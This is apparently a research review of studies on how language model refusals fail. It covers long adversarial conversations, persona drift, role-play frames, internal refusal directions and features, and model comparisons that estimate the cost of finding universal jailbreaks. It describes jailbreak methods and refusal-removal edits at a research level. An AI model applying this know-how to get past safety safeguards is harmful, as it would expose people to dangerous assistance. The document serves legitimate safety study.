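Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, had three open-weight models each converse with a second copy of the same model, which played a user who kept pursuing a harmful aim. Each conversation began with one of two prompts, one about specialised medical advice and one about weapons, and a classifier labelled every reply as safe or unsafe. For the first six replies, the researchers generated two alternatives for every message and followed all the branches. They then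 sampled single conversations up to the fifty-first reply.

| Reply | Safe replies, range over models and prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 85% to 100% | 96% |
| 6th | 38% to 61% | 49% |
| 51st | 15% to 44% | 31% |

Most of the decline happened early. The average fell by 47 points over the first six replies and by less than 20 over the next 45. The failure therefore did not require a very long conversation, though the replies kept getting worse.

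The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length, because every additional turn also brought more pressure from the user. It included no equally long harmless conversation that ended in the same request. The figures also give the share of unsafe replies at each point, including those in conversations that had already failed, so a late unsafe reply may simply continue an earlier failure.

Salmani and Lewis do offer one argument that the history itself matters. As the conversations went on, the classifier rated more of the user's messages as safe, yet the model's replies kept getting worse. If the replies depended only on the latest message, they should have improved. The researchers acknowledge a weakness in this argument, since a message can look harmless on its own but pursue the harmful aim by referring back to earlier turns.

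*State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) reports that compliance fell when the researchers shuffled or shortened the earlier dialogue and left the final query unchanged. A failure can therefore depend on the content and order of the earlier turns, so a test that copies only the last message is not a replication. Comparing attack success rates across studies is a less direct test of the effect of length, because conversational attacks can also differ in retries, search strategy and scoring, as *MT-JailBench* (2026) makes explicit.

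### Drift away from the assistant

A long conversation may cause persona drift, in which a model gradually departs from the character its developer trained it to have. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found significant drift within eight rounds when LLaMA-2-70B conversed with itself.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (*The Assistant Axis*, 2026) measured drift in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used the models' internal activity to calculate how closely each response resembled the model's usual behaviour as an assistant. Other models played the users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects: coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI.

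The subject of a conversation affected drift more than the number of turns did. The models stayed within their usual range throughout conversations about coding and writing, but drifted well outside it in conversations about emotional problems and the nature of AI. This happened in all three models, whichever model played the user. A claim that models drift "in long conversations" is therefore incomplete if it doesn't specify the subject.

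Lu and colleagues also tested how well the user's latest message predicted the model's next position on this scale. The message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous response. They conclude that the latest message matters more than the model's previous position. If so, drift does not build up with every turn, although the conversation so far influences what the user writes next.

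Drift is also distinct from harmful compliance. In a separate test, the researchers had models answer an unrelated question in one of 275 roles, then asked a harmful question in the next turn. The further the first answer was from the usual assistant, the more often the second was harmful, but the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52), so distance accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. The particular role also mattered, since a demon gave more harmful answers than an angel even though both were about equally far from the assistant. These conversations had only two turns, so the results link harmful answers to the role, not to conversation length.

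### Long conversations in character

The closest published test of length combined with fiction is *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave seven models the roles of eight fictional characters, including a vampire and a spaceship's computer, and also ran each model without a role. In some dialogues a user interviewed the character, and in others the user asked for everyday help, such as recipes and travel plans. Each dialogue ran for more than 100 rounds, longer than 99.99% of the conversations in WildChat, a large collection of real exchanges with chatbots.

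The researchers cut every dialogue at ten points and after each cut added test questions from XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that pairs unsafe questions with similar-sounding safe ones. Because the earlier turns did not build up to the test questions, this design separates the effect of length from that of persistent pressure much better than an adversarial conversation does.

At the start of the dialogues, models with a role refused fewer unsafe questions than models without one. As the dialogues got longer, they refused more of these questions and became more like the models without a role. They also portrayed their characters less well. Length therefore weakened the role's effect on refusal rather than adding to it. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the accumulating text dilutes the instruction to play the character.

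In the interviews, the models also refused more of the safe questions as the dialogue went on, so more refusals did not always mean better judgement. In the everyday dialogues, they refused fewer of the safe questions over time. In long dialogues, they refused unsafe questions more often after interviews than after everyday requests. Keeping the conversation centred on the character therefore made the models more cautious in general, the opposite of what one would expect if a longer fiction steadily wore down refusals.

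The scoring allows another interpretation. The judge counted only explicit refusals, and agreed with a human on 98% of a sample of 50 responses. But a character can avoid helping with harm without explicitly refusing. One comic character, asked about attacking a politician, answered as if the question were about criticising him. As the character faded, some such evasions may have turned into plain refusals, which would raise the refusal rate without reducing harmful compliance.

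The result also applies to a particular kind of fiction, in which the instruction to play the character appeared once, at the beginning, and the test questions had nothing to do with a plot. When a user keeps developing a story, each turn renews the setting, so dilution may matter less. Lu and colleagues found that writing conversations as a whole stayed close to the usual assistant, but requests to write in a particular voice were among the messages that led to drift. In a long creative exchange, the user's requests may therefore matter more than the length of the exchange.

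Evidence on harmful requests within long stories is more limited. A 2026 study of jailbreaks written as fan fiction reported a mean success rate of 0.731, and 0.924 for a multi-turn version, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of length. An experiment that did so would place the same request after a short story, a long story, and neutral text of each length, while keeping the number of turns and attempts fixed. None of these studies includes all four conditions, so they can't show whether a long story weakens refusal by more than the separate effects of story format and length combined.

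## Studies of what happens inside the model

The experiments described so far changed the prompt and recorded the response. Researchers who have a model's parameters can also examine and change the numbers the model computes between the two. This lets them investigate whether a role, a scenario and a set of instructions weaken refusal through different mechanisms or the same one.

A model processes text through a stack of layers. Each token has an internal state, a list of up to several thousand numbers, which every layer updates using the states of earlier tokens. After the last layer, the state of the final token determines the probabilities for the next token. The first word of an answer, which often shows whether the model is refusing, therefore depends directly on the state at the end of the prompt.

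### One direction for refusal

A direction is a fixed pattern of change across the numbers in a state, much as "north-east" on a map means equal amounts of north and east. A single number measures how far a state lies along a given direction, however many numbers the state contains. If the states for harmful requests lie further along some direction than those for harmless requests, this is only a correlation, and the difference may not affect the response. To test for a causal effect, researchers change the state along that direction, keep the prompt the same, and see whether the response changes.

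The best-known test of this kind supports a single-factor account of refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model's internal states, they found one direction that separated harmful from harmless instructions. Removing this direction sharply reduced refusals of 100 harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. One model, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. In these tests, the direction was necessary and sufficient for refusal.

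The researchers also tested how this direction is affected by a jailbreak, a string of characters that stops Qwen 1.8B from refusing when added after a harmful request. Across 128 requests, the string lowered the states along the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests. A random string of the same length left them high, so the extra length did not cause the drop. Attention heads bring information from earlier tokens into the current state. The heads that normally contribute most to refusal attended to the string instead of the request, which offers a partial explanation for the drop.

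This part of the work covers only one string and one small model. Arditi and colleagues also acknowledge they do not know what the direction represents, and suggest it could be "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. If it represents harm, a jailbreak that suppresses it causes the rest of the model to process a harmful request as harmless. If it represents refusal, the model can detect the harm and still answer.

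### Several directions, and harm without refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence for the second possibility. They compared the model's states at the end of the user's instruction with its states at the formatting tokens that chat software adds afterward. The states grouped by whether the request was harmful at the end of the instruction, and by whether the model refused at the formatting tokens. These groupings did not always match. In a task designed to separate harmfulness from refusal, changing the states along the harmfulness direction had the opposite effect on the answer from changing them along the refusal direction.

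Refusal also depended on the formatting tokens. Without them, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 96% to 58.9% in Llama-3-8B and by 15 to 17 percentage points in two other models. Most users never see these tokens, and a researcher who runs an open-weight model with slightly different formatting may fail to replicate a result without knowing why.

According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues also found that a model can still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak suppresses refusal. Zou and colleagues had earlier found this in 90% of successful jailbreaks, as cited in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026). Zou and colleagues also reported that added strings barely changed the representation of harmfulness, whereas Arditi and colleagues saw the direction they measured collapse. These results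 are compatible if Zou's team measured harmfulness and Arditi's measured something closer to refusal.

The refusal direction may not be unique. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for whole regions of directions that control refusal. In every model they tested, they found sets of up to five perpendicular directions for which any mixture in non-negative amounts also controlled refusal. These mixtures form a region called a cone. This shows that the refusal direction is one choice among many, but it doesn't show that different jailbreaks use different parts of the cone.

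### What a role-play frame changes

Role-play frames are closer to everyday jailbreaks than strings of odd characters. Chowdhury and colleagues measured what their frames did to the model's states at the request and at the tokens that introduce the answer. They averaged the states for harmful requests, averaged those for the harmless counterparts, and subtracted one from the other. The result is a contrast between harmful and harmless content. If r is this contrast for bare requests and δ is the contrast for the same requests inside a frame, the score is

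(δ · r) / (r · r)

The dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding the products. A score of 1 means the frame leaves the contrast at full strength along its original direction, and 0 means none of it remains along that direction.

On AdvBench requests that the models refused without the frame but not with it, the contrast kept a score of 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but fell to 0.09 to 0.14 at the start of the answer. On requests that the models still refused with the frame, the score at the start of the answer was 0.26 to 0.30. These main figures come from late layers of the three models that had enough requests of both kinds to compare.

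The frame removed at least 70% of the original contrast at the start of the answer even when the model still refused. A weak contrast there does not guarantee that refusal will fail, but on average only a third to a half as much contrast remained when refusal failed as when it held.

The score also combines changes in a contrast's length and direction. In Gemma, the contrast at the start of the answer shrank to about a quarter of its original length, which alone would give a score of about 0.25. The actual score was 0.11, so the contrast had also turned well away from its original direction. The change in system message that affected the other models did not affect Gemma's figures.

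The comparison between the two positions is weaker evidence than it appears. A token's state depends only on the text before it, and in these frames the response instructions come after the request, so they cannot affect the states at the request. Part of the high score there therefore results from the order of the text.

Findings also depend on which layer is measured. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) compared three forms of prompt in 108 matched sets and could tell the forms apart from the first layer onward. But a measurement of the model's internal state ranked a refused prompt above an answered one more than 95% of the time only from layer 31 onward. Prompts can therefore differ in early layers in ways that have little to do with refusal.

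### Reversing the change

To test whether the weakened contrast affects refusal, Chowdhury and colleagues then restored it at the start of the answer without changing the framed prompt. At the best settings, the models again refused every request in the group. When the researchers removed the contrast from bare requests, the models stopped refusing up to 96.8% of them. These effects are probably inflated, because the figures are the best results from a search over many layers and strengths, and the researchers built and tested the edits on the same requests. But the prompts did not change, so the internal states must have had some influence on refusal.

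The researchers ran a further experiment on requests they had not used to build the edits. For each part of the frame, they calculated the average change it made to the states, then reversed that change while leaving the part in the prompt. The table gives the effect on harmful compliance in percentage points, averaged over two frames.

| Part whose effect was reversed | Other parts present | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-14B |
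|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Scenario | −29.4 | −33.1 | −10.9 | −35.0 |
| Scenario | Instructions | −54.5 | −71.7 | −36.5 | −13.2 |
| Instructions | Persona and scenario | +1.6 | −10.4 | −4.1 | +2.6 |
| Scenario | Persona and instructions | −14.1 | −68.1 | −10.1 | +0.4 |
| Persona | Scenario and instructions | −3.7 | −16.1 | +0.5 | +0.2 |

Without a persona, reversing either part's effect lowered harmful compliance in all four models. With a persona, most of the effects were much smaller, so an internal edit that works with one prompt may do almost nothing with another.

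Edits to reverse the scenario's effect also raised refusal of the harmless counterparts, by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. An edit that makes Gemma refuse nearly everything will stop harmful answers too. The large reductions for Gemma in the table are therefore evidence that the edited states influence refusal, but not that the edit restored the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

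In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers found that the scenario's effect depended most on three attention heads in a single layer. Replacing these heads' outputs with those they produce when the scenario is absent cut harmful compliance by 56.2 points (95% interval 49.6 to 62.6). The instructions' effect depended most on a different layer's feed-forward module, which processes each token's state separately. Replacing its output in the same way cut harmful compliance by 33.3 points (27.5 to 39.3).

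Two parts of the frame had their largest measured effects in different places. The reverse experiment had a much weaker effect. Inserting head outputs from a prompt with the scenario into one without it raised harmful compliance by 20.5 points, and the equivalent insertion for a group of heads linked to the instructions raised it by 1.2. These heads therefore account for only part of the effect.

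The researchers also did not find a unique pathway. On a set of 32 requests, replacing the outputs of the feed-forward module cut harmful compliance by 40.6 points, replacing those of a group of attention heads cut it by 34.4, and replacing both cut it by 53.1. Although the two effects overlap, the module must have affected the answer by a route other than those heads, because its effect stayed the same when the researchers held the heads at their original outputs.

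### Different jailbreaks, different features

If all jailbreaks suppressed the same signal in the same way, a detector trained on some of them should recognise the rest. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, using five open-weight models and 10,800 attempts built from 300 harmful requests and 35 attack methods. They trained probes, small classifiers that use the model's internal state at the end of the prompt to predict whether an attempt will succeed. For methods included in the training data, the probes were right more than 80% of the time in three models and at least 70% in the other two.

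The researchers then left one jailbreak method out of the training data and tested the probes on it. In four of the models, average accuracy fell to between 41% and 64%, depending on the model and the type of probe. In Ministral-8B, which had no explicit safety training, it was 74% to 79%. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks rely on different features of the prompt.

Kirch and colleagues compare these figures with the 50% that guessing would achieve, which may be the wrong baseline. They trained the probes on an even mix of successes and failures, but when testing them on new methods they seem to have kept each method's natural success rate, which for Gemma never exceeded 35%. A probe could then do badly because its cut-off between success and failure is in the wrong place, even if it measures the right feature. They also accept that there may be universal features their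 probes cannot detect.

They also compared linear and non-linear probes. A linear probe gives each number in the model's state a fixed weight and adds up the results, so no feature can count for more when another is present. Non-linear probes can represent such interactions. Both kinds predicted success about equally well, but one type of non-linear probe was a better guide for changing the models' states. Without edits, the five models complied with an average of 21.0% of harmful requests. Edits guided by that probe lowered this to 4.8%, while edits guided by the linear probe lowered it only to 15.2%.

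How the researchers turned each probe into an edit may explain as much of the difference between the probes' results as non-linearity does, so the results may not mean that the features behind jailbreaks interact. A second type of non-linear probe reached only 12.8%, and it did worse than the linear probe when the aim was to raise compliance.

### Features that act as backups

Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, found a clearer case of dependence between features. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break a model's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each of 861 harmful prompts, they looked for a small set of features that the model needed to refuse. Together, these sets contained 110 distinct features in Llama-3.1-8B and 2,538 in Gemma-2-2B. Removing a prompt's set ended refusal for about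 70% of prompts in Llama and 33% in Gemma. Removing the same number of randomly chosen active features ended refusal for no prompts in Llama and five prompts in Gemma.

Many of the features in these sets were inactive on the prompts they came from, including 77 of the 110 in Llama. Removing an inactive feature should make no difference, so the researchers tried removing only the active ones. Refusal then ended on 372 prompts in Llama, down from roughly 600, and on 103 in Gemma, down from roughly 280. The researchers suggest that some features are backups, which become active only when others are removed. In Llama, 74% of the inactive features did become active at the tokens before the user's message after the researchers removed the active ones.

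This is a conjunctive failure inside the model. For some prompts, refusal ends only when both the main features and their backups are removed, much as a product fails only when every layer of its defence does. The backups also limit what a simple removal test can show. If the model still refuses after a feature is removed, that feature may still have been producing the refusal until a backup took over.

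The evidence for the individual features is weaker than the evidence for the backups. Prakash and colleagues note that two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features. Many of the features the researchers found relate to punctuation or programming and have no obvious link to harm. When three people assigned harm categories to a sample of features, their majority judgement matched the automatic labels only 13% of the time.

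### Explanations for single prompts

Researchers looking for a single mechanism behind jailbreaks usually average over many prompts, which can hide differences between them. Kumar and Ahuja instead explain one jailbreak at a time. They take a request that the model refuses when it is asked alone but answers when it is part of a jailbreak prompt, and look for the smallest set of internal changes that restores the refusal. Each change sets one feature at one token to the value it has when the request is asked alone.

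In Llama-3.1-8B, six to eight changes in the early layers were enough on average. In Gemma-3-27B, about nine were enough, but only from the middle layers onwards. Two earlier methods generally failed even after 20 changes. Much of the improvement came from recalculating the best next change after each one. The earlier methods rank all the changes once at the start, so they don't account for one change altering the effect of another.

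Kumar and Ahuja examined one jailbreak in detail and found that two changes in a middle layer restored the refusal. One strengthened a feature that is usually active on harmful requests, and the other weakened a feature associated with harmless requests for computer code. If these features are interpreted correctly, the jailbreak had both hidden the harm and made the request resemble ordinary programming. In an earlier layer, restoring the refusal took five changes. The last strengthened a feature associated with harmless questions, which should have made refusal less likely, and Kumar and Ahuja suspect that they have misunderstood what this feature represents.

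The method shows that individual prompts have short explanations. It is weaker evidence that the prompts fail for different reasons, because the main comparisons measure how few changes a prompt needs, not how much the sets of changes overlap. Features also have overlapping effects, so two different lists of features could describe much the same change. The main tests also use only the first token of a response to classify it as a refusal, but a model can begin with the usual opening of a refusal and still help.

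### Many causes outside, few inside

Someone who favours a single mechanism can accept most of these results and argue that the conditions all act through one shared bottleneck. As an invented example, suppose a model refuses whenever some internal signal is above 5, and a harmful request on its own produces a signal of 10. A persona lowers the signal by 3, a scenario by 3, and response instructions by 4. With any one of these, the signal is still 6 or 7 and the model refuses, but any two lower it to 3 or 4 and the model answers.

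The effects of the three parts add up inside the model, although the failure looks conjunctive from outside because no part causes it alone and any two together do. A threshold alone can produce an interaction between conditions in a factorial experiment, so such an interaction is not evidence that the conditions interact inside the model.

The example also fits some of the measurements. In the example, adding 3 back to the signal restores refusal when two parts are present, but when all three are present the signal starts at 0 and the same edit has no effect. Chowdhury and colleagues saw a similar pattern. Reversing the effect of the instructions worked less well with a persona in all four models, and reversing the effect of the scenario worked less well with a persona in every model except Gemma. However, the persona could also produce this pattern by opening a separate route to compliance.

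The most direct evidence for a bottleneck comes from Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*. They calculated refusal directions for 11 kinds of request that a model might decline, including hate speech, questions with missing information and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The directions differed considerably, with a typical cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 between pairs (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). Yet almost all of them had the same effect when added to the states of three small models, increasing refusal of harmful and harmless requests alike. The choice of direction changed the style of the refusal, such as whether the model raised a moral objection or briefly expressed confusion.

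At the strengths used for the paper's main results, most of the directions made the models refuse over 90% of all requests. Differences between directions are hard to detect when a model refuses nearly everything. Joad and colleagues report the same trade-off at lower strengths, although the directions for requests unrelated to safety took effect more gradually.

Removing directions gave a less uniform picture. The table shows the share of previously refused harmful prompts that the models no longer refused.

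| Direction removed | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one kind of request (range over 11) | 1% to 74% | 14% to 39% | 0% to 14% |
| From all 11 kinds together | 87% | 70% | 81% |

Refusal evidently depends largely on a component common to all the kinds of refusal, as the bottleneck argument predicts. But a direction calculated from only one kind usually captures too little of that component. The figures for single kinds are hard to reconcile with the paper's text, which describes refusals on safety grounds as collapsing once the general safety direction is removed. The discrepancy may come from which prompts each test included.

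Joad and colleagues found a similar structure when they broke the states down into features. A small core of features recurred across the kinds of refusal, while many others appeared in only one or a few. Kumar and Ahuja's results also suggest that separate influences converge. In Llama's early layers, the changes that restored refusal fell mostly on the user's text, but by the middle layers they had shifted towards the formatting tokens just before the answer.

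A bottleneck for refusal can't fully explain harmful compliance. In the factorial experiment, two versions of the frame had almost identical refusal rates but differed by 15 points in harmful compliance, so something other than a refusal signal must affect whether an answer contains real help. The backup features also complicate the explanation, because suppressing the usual source of the signal may not be enough.

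For small open-weight models, the most plausible account is a partial bottleneck. Different conditions change different computations, but much of their effect on refusal passes through a few shared directions near the start of the answer. Failures would then appear to require a combination of conditions, even without a special mechanism for each combination. A direct test would measure the shared signal in all eight versions of a frame. It would check whether the parts' separate effects on the signal add up, and whether a given level of the signal leads to refusal equally often regardless of which parts produced it.

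## The same tests run on different models

Most of the studies of internal states used small open-weight models, and the same edit often had different effects even from one of these models to another. Other researchers have kept the inputs fixed and changed the model, which treats the model as one of the conditions of a failure.

### What changes when the model changes

Models from different companies differ at once in the text they learned from, the training that taught them to refuse, and how much they reason before answering. The products built on them also differ in filters, system prompts and default settings. Most outside testers reach a model through its company's API, which lets other software send it requests, and see only the combined result of these conditions. They can show that a frame's effect depends on the model, but usually not which difference between the models is responsible.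 For example, Tang and colleagues tested eight models, and claims that a fiction was real sharply raised refusals in only one.

The same model name can also cover different settings. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* reports that switching on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast cuts its attack success rate in multi-turn conversations by 44.83 percentage points. The rate also depends on whether the test uses single messages or conversations. Across 15 models, the rate in conversations ranged from 34.74 points below the single-message rate (Nova Lite) to 55.25 points above it (Gemini 3 Pro). An attempt to replicate a failure on "the same model" therefore has to match both the reasoning setting and the form of the test.

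### A thousand random combinations

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compares four leading models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. The researchers, from the non-profit FAR.AI, collected 67 known jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and wrote software that can combine them in more than 100 million ways. They tested 1,000 combinations drawn at random and another 500 that an experienced tester put together.

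The test set contained 360 harmful requests, with 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and computer security. Running every combination on every request would have been impractical, so the researchers screened the combinations first. A combination had to succeed on at least four of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 others. The researchers ran those that passed both stages on all 72 requests in that domain. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

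| Model | Bare requests that got harmful help, out of 360 | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 15 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 18 | 231 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The figures for bare requests count any request that got harmful help in at least one of ten attempts. Gemini and Sol score the same on this measure and differ only when jailbreaks are added. This is an interaction between the model and the rest of the input, and a comparison that used only bare requests would not have shown it.

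Failure to recognise harm does not explain the difference, at least for bare requests. When the researchers asked the models to label each request as harmful or harmless, 1,439 of the 1,440 answers were "harmful", counting blocked or refused attempts as "harmful".

Combining techniques was not enough by itself, since only 6.3% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks on Grok and 1.8% on Gemini. When the expert chose the combinations, those shares rose to 77% and 46%. The expert's combinations mostly exploited the same weak points as the random ones, because both did best in the same domains (a rank correlation of 0.93 over the two models and five domains). Some techniques raised success in both models and every domain, while others had mixed effects. The random draws don't show which parts of a successful combination were necessary, since that would require removing them one at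 a time.

A new version of a model can also change which failures appear. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for biological requests to Grok 4.3, but none were for Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. Someone who retested only biological requests would have concluded that the update had fixed the problem.

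### What a jailbreak costs

The leaderboard's main figure is the cost of finding one universal jailbreak by random search. The researchers divided what they spent on the search by the number of jailbreaks they found, which gave $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. They found none for Sol and Fable, so they calculated a lower bound of about $14,200 instead.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, describes the spread in costs as more than a hundredfold, and the lower bound for Sol and Fable is indeed about 245 times the figure for Grok. But only the costs for Grok and Gemini come from actual jailbreaks, and they differ by a factor of about five. The same lower bound applies wherever the search found no jailbreak, including for biological requests to Grok and Gemini, so it does not measure how well Sol or Fable resists attack.

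Timm and colleagues also made a second estimate, for an attacker who stops at the first confirmed universal jailbreak. Roughly,

expected cost = price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried

The attacker tries each combination on eight requests and drops it if it fails on more than half. The attacker then tests the remaining combinations on 103 requests, enough to distinguish a success rate of 85% from one of 75%. The estimate also discounts near-duplicates, because ten versions of one idea are harder to find at random than ten separate ideas.

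| Assumed attacker | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Sol and Fable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screens on eight requests first | $164 | $393 | More than $14,200 |
| Tests every combination in full | $925 | $3,300 | More than $14,200 |

These are medians over the five domains. The gap between Grok and the lower bound shrinks to a factor of about 87 for the first attacker and 15 for the second. The ranking stays the same under every assumption the researchers tried, and the true gap could be much larger than any of these ratios. But both the "more than a hundredfold" figure and which domain is Grok's weakest depend on the method of calculation. Computer security is the cheapest domain at $24 when the researchers divide spending by jailbreaks found, but on the second estimate it costs $206, more than any other domain in which the random search succeeded. All the figures assume an attacker who already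 has FAR.AI's software.

The announcement also overstates what $58 buys. It describes an attack that extracts harmful information in every domain tested, but a jailbreak counted if it worked in just one domain, and neither search found a universal jailbreak for biological requests to Grok 4.5.

### What "none found" establishes

The zeros for Sol and Fable are good evidence that these services resist the kinds of combinations that broke the other two. The expert's 500 tests are the most informative, because 385 of them worked on Grok.

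The conditions differed slightly, although the announcement describes them as identical. The first screening ran Sol and Fable at medium reasoning effort and the other two models at high. Timm and colleagues note that more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so this difference should have made Sol and Fable easier to jailbreak. Gemini also had a much lower limit on response length, but this may have cut off fewer than 0.1% of responses.

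The random search provides less evidence about the combinations nobody tried. If a share p of all combinations works, the chance that 1,000 random draws all fail is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. At that share, 100 million combinations would still include about 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The calculation is approximate because the researchers spread their sample evenly over the main techniques instead of over all combinations.

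Timm and colleagues also excluded attacks that revise a prompt in response to the model's answers. They did so because of the cost, but acknowledged that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, states that the Institute's experts found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested. The report covers models released up to October 2025, so it predates Sol and Fable, but it shows how much the results can depend on the effort put into searching for jailbreaks.

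Errors by the judge could hide jailbreaks too. On 600 responses that people also labelled, FAR.AI's automated judge counted 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes. If it missed successes at that rate for every combination, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach the 75% threshold. For biological requests, where the judge missed a third of successes, even a jailbreak that always worked would score only about 67%. The miss rate must vary between combinations, because ten of them passed the threshold for biological requests to Grok 4.3. Still, finding no biological jailbreaks in the random search is weaker evidence of safety than it would be with a more accurate judge.

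This problem probably matters less for Sol and Fable. The labelled sample included 100 random responses from each of two earlier models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. After a second review, people found no successful jailbreak in either set.

### Separating the model from its filters

Timm and colleagues measured how often each service blocked bare requests before the model generated anything. The table averages their two sets of requests.

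| Subject of the bare requests | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 39% | 1% | 1% | 100% |
| Biological | 82% | 99% | 90% | 100% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6% | 0% | 11% | 100% |
| Explosives | 0% | 0% | 8% | 100% |
| Computer security | 0% | 0% | 88% | 100% |

Fable and Sol have the same leaderboard score but seem to reach it differently. Anthropic's service blocked every bare request, so these results don't show how Fable itself would have responded. OpenAI's service let through nearly all the requests about chemical weapons and explosives, and Sol did not give harmful help with any of them, so in those domains the model itself was refusing.

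The filter may explain why Gemini withstood the random search in only one domain. Google's service blocked almost all the biological requests, and the search found no universal jailbreak for them. It blocked almost nothing in the other four domains, and the search found jailbreaks in each. Grok fits this pattern less well. Its service blocked over a third of the chemical requests when they were sent without a jailbreak, but the search still found jailbreaks in that domain.

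All these rates are for requests without a jailbreak. A jailbreak may get a request past a filter that would otherwise have stopped it, so the table is only indirect evidence about the jailbreak tests. FAR.AI's jailbreak results are for the whole service, so they are not comparable with OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, which covered the model alone.

A model's safeguards can depend on how people access it, even when the parameters stay the same. The UK AI Security Institute points out that people who download an open-weight model can switch off its filters and cheaply remove its trained refusals, and that the developer cannot patch their copies.

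### Thirty attacks on ten models

Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) made a wider comparison, mostly of older models, in *Jailbreak Foundry*. Their system turns jailbreak papers into working code, and on average its versions of the attacks came close to the published success rates. They ran 30 attacks on ten models, using AdvBench requests and the same judge throughout.

Of the 30 attacks, 20 succeeded on at least half the requests in six or more models. When the threshold was raised to 70% of requests, only 13 did.

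The average for a model can be just as misleading as the average for an attack.

| Model | Mean success rate over 30 attacks | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 78.8% | 50% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.5% | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9.1% | 0% | 82% |

For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the mean success rate is a reasonable guide to how individual attacks perform, because every attack worked at least half the time. It is a poor guide for GPT-OSS-120B, where half the attacks never succeeded and two, with success rates of 82% and 51.1%, account for nearly half of the mean. A tester who chose one of those two would report a serious weakness, but most other testers would not find one.

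The success rate of a single attack also varies widely between models. One attack succeeded on 0% of requests to GPT-OSS-120B, 94% of those to GPT-5.1 and 100% of those to Qwen3-14B. If the attack was first reported on GPT-5.1 or Qwen3-14B and then failed to replicate on GPT-OSS-120B, both results would be correct.

Averaging over models can also hide differences between two kinds of attack. Some attacks use the model's answers to revise their prompts, while others generate many random variants and keep the best. These are their mean success rates on two of the models.

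| Kind of attack | GPT-4 | GPT-5.1 | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revises prompts after seeing answers | 71.5% | 26.8% | 49.2% |
| Generates random variants | 45.0% | 50.9% | 48.0% |

The averages are almost equal, but the kind of attack that works better on one model works worse on the other. Only five of the attacks use random variation, and two of these are versions of a single method that reached 94% and 90% on GPT-5.1. The other three average about 24%, slightly below the attacks that revise their prompts. GPT-5.1 may therefore be weak against that one method rather than random variation in general.

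The choice of models also affects the count of 20 out of 30. The ten models include GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-2-7B, and replacing them with newer ones could change the count considerably. For 28 of the attacks, Fang and colleagues set out to match a published result on GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which are both among the ten. Attacks that researchers developed or selected for their success on those two models have an advantage on them. The attacks also ran with the budgets their papers specified, so a higher rate can reflect more attempts as well as a better method.

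### Whether more capable models are safer

A more capable model might be safer because it can recognise a harmful aim through more kinds of disguise, or easier to attack because it can follow more complicated prompts. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. The R² was 0.097, so a straight-line relationship with GPQA score accounts for less than 10% of the variation in robustness. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the institute, Davies describes the trend as slightly positive.

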